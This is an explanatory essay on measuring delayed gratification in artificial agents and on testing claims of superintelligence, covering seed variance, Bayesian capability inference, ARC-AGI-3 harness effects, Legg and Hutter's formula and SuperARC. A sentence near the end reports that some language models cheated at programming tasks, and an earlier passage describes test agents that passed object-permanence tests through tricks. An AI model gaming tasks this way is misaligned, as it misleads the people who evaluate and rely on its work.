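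Researchers have known for years that chance variation between training runs can distort reinforcement learning results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that Henderson and colleagues (2018) changed only the random seed and obtained learning curves that did not overlap. It also reports that Agarwal and colleagues (2021) studied a popular set of Atari games and found that, when average scores from five runs per game were compared, a change that made no real difference looked like an improvement more than half the time. Some widely cited advances disappeared or reversed once Agarwal and colleagues accounted for this uncertainty.

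Agarwal and colleagues recommend dropping the best and worst quarter of runs before averaging, so that a few unusual seeds do not dominate. This is useful for comparing algorithms, but it could mislead in a delay test. If 4 agents out of 20 never discover the better food and the other 16 always wait for it, the trimmed average is a perfect score. The four failures matter because they show that the training method failed to produce waiting in a fifth of the agents. Researchers should report each agent separately.

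In animal research, a failed replication is seldom conclusive, because the original researchers can usually attribute the different result to a difference in the setting or the animals. In a survey of 210 researchers cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about 90% agreed that replication is important in their field, and 79% disagreed that there is enough of it. With simulated agents, others can run the same code in the same arena with new seeds, so a different result is much harder to explain away like this.

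Researchers sometimes leave disappointing results unpublished, and machines make this problem worse because a team could easily train dozens of versions of an agent and report only the one that waits. The encyclopedia describes preregistration, in which researchers publish their methods and planned analysis before they collect data. For the protocol above, they could publish the table of predictions, the number of seeds and the definition of a pass before training begins.

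### What a body adds and what it costs

A program can be given the same choice between rewards without an arena, as a line of text or a pair of buttons. An embodied agent, however, is not told that there is a choice. It must notice both kinds of food, work out which is which from what it sees, and control its movements for the whole delay.

In a spatial environment, a researcher can also vary the temptation by placing the small food far away, within reach, or directly on the route to the better food. If an agent gives in more often when the small food is closer, even though the extra walking makes almost no difference to the reward, something other than the value of the two options affects its behaviour. A list of options in a prompt has no real equivalent of this change in distance. The agent can also turn away or move off, as some animals and children do, although such movements may only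 be its way of keeping time.

The third benefit is comparability. Researchers can copy the layout of an animal experiment, including its controls, and look for the same pattern of successes and failures. Firestone says that the organisers of the Animal-AI Olympics, which ironbar and Trrrrr entered, proposed two playgrounds for this purpose, one virtual and the other a physical copy of it. He thought they would still find it hard to interpret differences in success without considering what limits each kind of subject.

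Having a body gives an agent many more ways to fail. Suppose an agent correctly identifies both foods in 90% of trials, walks to its target successfully in 80%, and avoids stumbling into the small food during the delay in 90%. If these are independent, an agent with perfect patience would still succeed in only about 65% of trials. A researcher who read the score as a measure of patience would wrongly attribute the failures to impatience.

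*Articulated Animal AI* shows how large these demands can be. Because its agent has to learn to walk, the designers added a level below the original ten, with food directly in front of the agent, so it could first learn to move towards food. The agent's camera resolution can be as low as 8 by 8 pixels, which might make a small piece of food invisible from across the arena. The agent also loses a point, the value of a small piece of food (size 1), whenever it hits a wall, so it might learn to stay still for reasons unrelated to waiting.

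Agents could be required to pass the environment's easier levels before attempting the delay task. Testing a model without a body makes the sources of failure fewer and easier to list, but Ying and colleagues cite evidence that extra demands can also hide what language models are able to do.

### Estimating an ability from graded tasks

Entry requirements help only if an agent clearly passes or fails them. Many agents walk and see only moderately well, so researchers have to work out how much each weakness lowers their scores. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for doing this.

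They describe each task by its demands, such as how far away the food is, and each agent by its abilities, on the same scales. An agent is likely to succeed at part of a task if its ability exceeds the demand, and to fail if it falls short. Where a task requires several abilities at once, they multiply the probabilities of success for each, since good navigation is no use to an agent that cannot see. A computer program then estimates the abilities that best explain the agent's whole record of successes and failures, and how uncertain those estimates are.

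In a hypothetical example, two agents each succeed in 40% of trials with an 80-step delay. The researchers also test both agents in the same arena with no delay, where the food is already on the floor.

| Agent | No delay | 20 steps | 40 steps | 80 steps | 160 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 64% | 40% | 16% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Agent A can reach the food in 80% of trials, so its 40% success rate at 80 steps means it holds out about half the time. On this scale, its ability to wait is about 80 steps. Agent B fails just as often when there is no delay, so waiting does not lower its score, and its low score comes entirely from seeing or moving badly. The two agents would have looked equally patient in a single test at 80 steps.

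Burden and colleagues first applied the method to 68 programs from the Animal-AI competition, using 69 simple tasks that differed in the size, distance and position of the food. One program passed 54% of them and failed more often when the food was smaller, further away or initially behind it, so the method gave it middling scores for navigation and vision. Another passed 36%, but its failures depended little on these features, so the method gave it low ability scores and attributed more of its results to chance. The estimates predicted results on tasks that the researchers had set aside, and for programs with success rates between 20% and 70%, they were better predictors than the overall success rate.

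Trrrrr, one of the competition entries that took a delay test, passed 99% of these simple tasks, so poor vision or navigation in general probably does not explain why it failed the delay task with the ramp. The simple tasks did not test how it handled ramps, however, so difficulty with ramps remains a possible explanation.

Nobody knew the true abilities of those programs, so the researchers then tested the method on imaginary agents whose abilities they had specified. One team made up the results of 30 such agents on a set of tests for object permanence, and a second team, without knowing the designs, tried to work out what each agent could do. The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly. It did especially well with agents that understood hidden objects but had some other weakness, such as trouble with platforms.

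The method did not detect the agents that the first team called fraudsters, which used tricks such as going to the place where they had last seen the food. This usually looks the same as knowing that the food still exists. The method also misjudged an agent that could find hidden objects only when they were under cups, because nobody had specified that the type of task might matter. It can divide a score only among the abilities that researchers have thought of, so it cannot identify one they left out.

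Analyses of delay tests must account for whether the wait was worthwhile for the agent. If researchers treated the delay as the only demand, they would conclude that any agent whose discount factor made longer waits pointless had a limited ability to wait.

Unlike the factor analysis of the jays, this approach needs only one subject. That is an advantage with machines, because the comparison group changes as developers release new systems, and so do any scores that depend on it. But the approach needs many more tasks. Burden and colleagues say the greatest difficulty is the detailed knowledge needed to list the demands and build tests that vary them systematically.

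### Whether behaviour can settle the matter

Any pattern of behaviour has more than one possible cause, so no set of tests could prove that an agent anticipates a reward. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* quotes Starzak and Gray, who write that "associative hypotheses can be constructed post-hoc for every experimental outcome". If an agent passed all five conditions of the protocol, a critic could still propose that it had learned a separate rule for each. Ying and colleagues trace a version of this argument to the philosopher Ned Block, who held that a system could give human-like answers without any real thinking.

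Tests can make one explanation much more likely than another. The objection is correct that they don't provide proof, but scientists rarely have proof. Suppose the researchers initially consider the four explanations in the table equally likely. They put the better food behind the transparent wall, and the agent takes the small food at once. If an agent that anticipates would do this 90% of the time, and an agent of any other type 5% of the time, the probability that the agent anticipates rises from 25% to about 86%.

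Suppose a critic now suggests a fifth explanation, that the agent has learned to take the nearest food whenever a wall blocks something. This rule predicts the result as well as anticipation does. If all five explanations start out equally likely, anticipation and the new rule each have a probability of only about 46% after the test, so the first calculation put the probability of anticipation too high. But the new rule also implies that the agent will wait when there is no wall and the delay is 150 steps. If the agent takes the small food at once there too, and the same 90% and 5% apply, the probability of anticipation rises to about 94%.

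These figures depend on invented probabilities, and a sixth explanation could lower them again. But each new explanation has to account for all the results so far, which gets harder as conditions are added. Alex Taylor and colleagues, whose proposal the *Stanford Encyclopedia* describes, recommend looking beyond success to a subject's errors, limits and biases, which they call signatures. Two processes that both produce success are less likely to produce the same mistakes. In a delay test, signatures would include when the agent gives up, how its choices shift as the reward grows, and which changes to the arena confuse it.

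Researchers can also look inside an artificial agent, for example by changing a signal that seems to represent the coming reward and seeing whether the agent still waits. And they can keep a complete record of a simulated agent's training. If someone claims that the agent had already learned to take the nearest food whenever a wall was in the way, researchers can check whether it ever had the chance to learn that. People who study animals lack this advantage, because a critic can always suppose that a jay once learned something relevant that no one saw.

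## Testing claims of superintelligence

Strong evidence that an agent anticipates a later reward would still concern only one ability, while a claim of superintelligence covers nearly all of them. Researchers testing such a claim face too many domains to examine, tests with too few hard questions, answers that nobody can grade, and scores that depend on the software around the model.

### Too many domains to examine

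How much a tester has to examine depends on the definition of superintelligence. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) uses the mathematician I. J. Good's definition, which requires a machine to far surpass people in every intellectual activity. One confirmed weakness refutes a claim of superintelligence in this sense, but not necessarily in Bostrom's, which requires superiority in only "virtually all" domains.

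Nobody can test every domain, but a random sample would help. Suppose researchers could list all domains, draw 50 at random, and find that a system greatly outperforms people in every one. Using the same exact method that gave the limits for separately trained agents, they could say with 95% confidence that the system does so in at least about 93% of all domains. Raising that figure to 99% would take 367 successes and no failures. But no such list exists, and researchers tend to choose tasks that are short and easy to score, so they may leave out the domains where the system is weakest.

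Combining the results into one score is also difficult. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes the weighting of different areas as a fundamental problem for any intelligence test. If a system plays chess far better than any person but plans a journey worse than a child, its average score depends on how much each task counts.

### Tests that run out of hard items

Once systems get nearly everything right on a test, it can no longer show whether they are slightly or far better than people. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from ARC Prize, reached this point within months. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored as much as 99.9%, according to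 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

Researchers can sometimes learn more from a saturated test by measuring how efficiently a system succeeds. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. In the more favourable of two set-ups, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines.

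This is good evidence that Astra masters such games faster than a typical player. However, the players were not chosen for their skill at puzzles, and beating their median is much easier than beating the best of them. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would be a weaker claim than superintelligence. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

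### Answers that people cannot check

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. A computer may take years to find the two prime factors of a very large number, but anyone with a calculator program can multiply them to see if they are right. Testers can therefore set problems of this kind that they could not solve themselves.

Other answers cannot be checked this way. If a system produced a thirty-year economic plan for a country, experts could say whether it looked sensible, but they might prefer a plausible plan to a better one that they did not understand. The more a system exceeds people in such a domain, the less qualified they are to judge its work. Waiting to see whether the plan's predictions come true might take decades, and even then the experts would not know how another plan would have turned out.

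Tests concentrate on mathematics, programming and games because success in them is easy to recognise. A system could do superbly in all three, and the claim that it is superintelligent would still be untested in areas where quality is a matter of judgement. Success is also easy to recognise in tests of delayed gratification, because a researcher can calculate from the rewards, the delay and the discount factor whether waiting was the better choice.

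### Scores that depend on the surrounding software

A language model needs software called a harness to play a game. The harness shows the model the state of the game, carries out its actions, and determines what information it keeps from earlier moves. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness used features that OpenAI had designed for Astra. It preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations to fit in its memory.

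| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The harness mattered more than reasoning effort, since Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

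OpenAI had already found a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI ran this comparison and had an interest in the result, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra support it.

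Comparisons that ignore the harness can mislead. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the lower score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web had made the same comparison in its launch coverage. With the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

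There are arguments for each of Astra's two scores. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize told OpenAI that it avoids developers' own settings so that it can compare models fairly. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. But people remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so the Provider Adapter may be closer to the conditions the human players had. In a third harness, Astra could also write and run its own programs, such as a maze solver. The human players had no such tools, and ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

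Anyone who claims that a system is superintelligent, or reports results from a delay test with many steps, should specify the harness and tools as well as the model. If the harness discards a model's reasoning after each step, the model may take the small reward because it no longer has access to its plan, which would look like impatience.

### A formula for universal intelligence

Some researchers have tried to avoid choosing particular tests by defining intelligence mathematically. Legg and Hutter start from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turn it into a weighted sum:

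Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count the most.

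Suppose one environment takes 5 bits to describe, which gives it a weight of 1/32, and another takes 20, which gives it a weight of about one in a million. An agent that earns half the possible reward in the simple environment adds 0.016 to its score, while one that is perfect in the complex environment adds only 0.000001. Legg and Hutter use this weighting to show why the chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because it played one complex game superbly but could not exploit the simplest patterns elsewhere.

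They considered using a discount factor but rejected it because it limits how far ahead an agent plans. With a factor of 0.95, an agent looks about 20 steps ahead, but there is always some task that requires looking further. Instead, they limited the total reward in each environment, which keeps the sum of rewards finite without discounting.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Finding the shortest description of an environment would require running every shorter program to check whether it produced the same environment, but some of these programs never stop, and no general method can identify all the programs that run forever. Legg and Hutter present the formula as a definition rather than a practical test. Researchers could estimate the score from a finite sample of environments, but a system might do well in the sample and badly elsewhere.

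The formula also depends on the programming language used to measure the descriptions. Legg and Hutter argue that changing the language makes little difference, because it adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description. But adding even 10 bits to an environment's description divides its weight by about 1,000, so two reasonable languages could rank the same agents differently.

Even an exact score would not settle whether a system is superintelligent. It would have to be compared with a human score, and Legg and Hutter do not know how well people would do. They suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning programs, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory information. A system could also score higher than people overall but do worse in many of the domains that matter to people.

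### Undecidability and evidence about one machine

Another formal argument concerns whether anyone could prove that a machine is intelligent. A trait is undecidable if no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has it. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that any trait that depends only on a program's output for each input is undecidable, unless all programs have the trait or none do. Fox reports that Alfonseca and colleagues used the theorem in 2021 to conclude that intelligence is undecidable, and so is whether a machine will avoid harming people.

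Fox argues that their proof fails because intelligence probably also depends on how a program works. He imagines a version of ChatGPT that gives the same answers but takes a year over each one. Most people would consider it less intelligent. Rice's theorem does not cover traits that depend on speed. Fox thinks superintelligence depends on speed even more clearly, since a machine that surpasses people in everything must beat them at very fast chess.

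He does not prove that superintelligence is decidable, either. He conjectures that superintelligence requires a limit on running time, and he shows that some traits outside Rice's theorem are also undecidable. The question remains open until someone defines intelligence more precisely.

Even if superintelligence is undecidable, researchers can still collect evidence about a particular machine, and for some machines they might find a proof. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, but not a correct answer about a particular one. For example, no procedure can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop, but a program whose only instruction is to print "hello" clearly will. Fox also notes that people don't have to judge an arbitrary machine, because they decide what goes into the ones they build.

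### SuperARC and the Cattell-Horn-Carroll proposal

*SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2026) applies part of the mathematical approach in a test that avoids questions about human knowledge. The test measures whether a system can find a short rule behind a sequence. The researchers reason that someone who understands a pattern can describe it in less space than it takes to list it, and can also predict how it continues.

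In the main test, they gave language models 100 short sequences of zeros and ones and asked for a formula that would reproduce each. They sorted the correct answers into copies of the sequence, lists of the positions of the ones, and other formulas, which they considered real attempts at a rule. The score is

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

where ρ₁ is the share of answers that were other formulas, ρ₂ the share that listed positions, and ρ₃ the share that were copies. Each δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much those answers compressed the sequences. The table shows some of the results.

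| System | Other formulas | Positions listed | Copies | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference method (CTM/BDM) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| o1-mini | 0% | 64% | 0% | 36% | 0.034 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0% | 81% | 0% | 19% | 0.033 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 |

GPT-4.5 reproduced every sequence but scored only 0.042, because it never found anything shorter than a list of positions. When the researchers added sequences of ordinary whole numbers, the models did much better, probably because they had memorized formulas for well-known sequences. All of these models are well behind those of late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

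The low scores partly reflect the scoring rule. Claude 3.5 got 80% of its answers wrong and Claude 3.7 only 19%, yet they tied because a few real formulas count as much as many lists. If a sequence has no pattern, copying it may be the best possible answer, but a copy earns at most a hundredth of the credit. The models may also have had no reason to look for a short formula if the instructions asked only for one that worked.

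Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues use their own method as the reference that represents superintelligence in their ranking, and they state that it achieves a perfect score by design. But it specialises in finding short programs, and nobody would expect it to hold a conversation or plan a journey, so a system can score perfectly with very few abilities. The test could support a claim that a system is good at finding hidden rules, or count against a claim that it predicts optimally. Without scores from people, it could not show that the system outperforms them, and the researchers do not necessarily expect people to do well.

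*A Definition of AGI*, published by Hendrycks and colleagues in October 2025, bases its test on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which psychologists developed from decades of human test results. The model divides intelligence into broad abilities such as reasoning, memory and visual processing. The test scores a system on ten such abilities, each worth 10%, against the standard of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 just under 60%, with almost nothing for storing new long-term memories.

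Such a profile could support a claim that a system matches an educated adult across a broad range of mental abilities. It could also expose a gap that would refute a claim of superiority in everything, but only if researchers look at the ten scores separately, because a system could reach 90% overall with no ability in one area. Even a score of 100% would not show that a system greatly exceeds people, because the scale stops at the level of an educated adult.

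### Whether reward can show foresight

All these proposals have to specify what counts as doing well. Legg and Hutter use reward, which Joseph Chen disputes in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, using the marshmallow test. He argues that measuring reward at every stage overrates greedy agents, and that if we measure it at the end, we cannot tell whether a subject foresaw the result or was lucky.

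The first objection does not apply to discounted return, which counts later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that waits 40 steps for 3 units scores 2.01, while a greedy agent that takes 1 unit immediately scores 1. With a factor of 0.9, the greedy agent scores higher, so Chen's concern does apply when the factor is too low for the task.

Legg and Hutter's measure has no discount factor, and one of their examples is in effect a small delay test. At the bottom of a playground slide, an agent can rest for a small reward or climb for none. If it climbs, it can slide down on the next step and get 16 times the reward for resting on that step. All rewards halve with each step so that the total stays finite. An agent that always rests collects 1/16 in total, while one that keeps climbing and sliding collects 1/3. The short-sighted agent's total is less than a fifth of the other's,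 so the measure does not overrate greed in this example.

Chen's second objection is stronger, and Legg and Hutter agree that success in a single case proves little. They imagine a game in which a player gets $10 for each "yes", until an unannounced round in which "yes" is fatal. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "no" in that round and survive.

Their remedy is to average over many situations. A subject that chooses at random between waiting and taking the small reward will wait in all of ten trials only about once in 1,000 attempts. Repetition alone would not expose a fixed habit of waiting, but varied delays would. Suppose that γ is 0.99 and that the 3 units arrive after 40 steps in half of the trials and after 150 in the other half, when their discounted value is only 0.66. The average return is then 1 for an agent that always takes the small reward, 1.34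 for one that always waits, and 1.50 for one that waits only when the delayed reward is worth more.

This still does not prove foresight, because an agent could earn 1.50 by following a stored rule about when to wait. Chen is right that reward alone cannot show foresight, but the same is true of any other measure of behaviour. His definition combines the ability to predict the future with the ability to benefit from the prediction, so researchers could also test an agent's predictions separately, for instance by asking a language model when the reward will arrive. A correct prediction would add useful evidence, though it too could come from a memorised rule.

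### What a delay test contributes

Passing a delay test is very weak evidence of superintelligence. Hammer's simple programs could learn to wait, and the eight language models that Bogdanov and colleagues tested nearly always waited when they had no character to play. The usual tests also have a low ceiling. A subject gets the top score by waiting whenever that brings a better reward, so a superintelligent system would score the same as a patient child.

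Suppose we initially give a claim of superintelligence a probability of 10%. Suppose also that a superintelligent system would fail the test 1% of the time, perhaps because of an unforeseen problem with the test, and other systems would fail 20% of the time. A pass then raises the probability only to about 12%, while a failure lowers it to about 0.6%. The percentages are invented, but a failure on any easy test would realistically change the probability much more than a pass.

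A failure can disprove a claim of superintelligence only if it is robust. Researchers first need to rule out simpler causes, such as poor vision, a misunderstood rule or a delay too long to be worthwhile, and they should test a language model with more than one harness. If people pass under the same conditions and the system keeps failing, it does not surpass people in every domain, so it is not superintelligent in Good's sense.

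Under Bostrom's definition, someone defending a claim of superintelligence could still call a failed delay test an exception. That defence would be weak if the system also abandoned long projects whenever a quicker gain was available, because this would affect its performance in many domains. Researchers would have to test for this directly, since a failure in a delay test may not extend to other work. In Ozer and Nti's results, a model's tendency to discount more steeply under pressure had no clear relationship to whether it cheated at programming.

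Researchers could raise the test's ceiling by making the best choice hard to work out. They might offer many rewards with uncertain sizes and delays, so that even careful adults make mistakes, and measure how close people and the system come to the highest possible return. A large, consistent advantage for the system would support a claim that it is superior at this kind of decision. However, the advantage might come from better calculation and have little to do with resisting temptation.

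### Whether human and animal tests are the wrong yardstick

Critics object that tests designed for people and animals are a poor way to judge machines. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues consider the usual intelligence tests biased towards circular reasoning, because these tests use human thinking as the model of intelligence and then measure how closely others resemble it. Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests include memory and arithmetic problems that are trivial for a computer. Waiting may be similarly easy for a program that has learned the right action.

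This is a good reason not to infer general intelligence from a high score, but human tests are still relevant to superintelligence. A claim of superintelligence says that a system greatly exceeds people, and nobody can establish that without measuring both on the same tasks. Rejecting every such comparison as unfair means giving up the evidence needed to support the claim.

Tests that avoid human questions also involve choices, which may be reasonable but are no more neutral than choosing a task that people find important. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues chose to use sequences of zeros and ones and to give a copied sequence a hundredth of the credit. Legg and Hutter's ranking can depend on the choice of programming language.

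Legg and Hutter note that when a subject has to learn a task through rewards, the result depends on both how well it can do the task and how quickly it discovers what the task is. Animal research is useful here because researchers have long had to separate the two, as in the door training for the cuttlefish. The same precaution applies to a reinforcement learning agent, but less to a language model that can read the rule.
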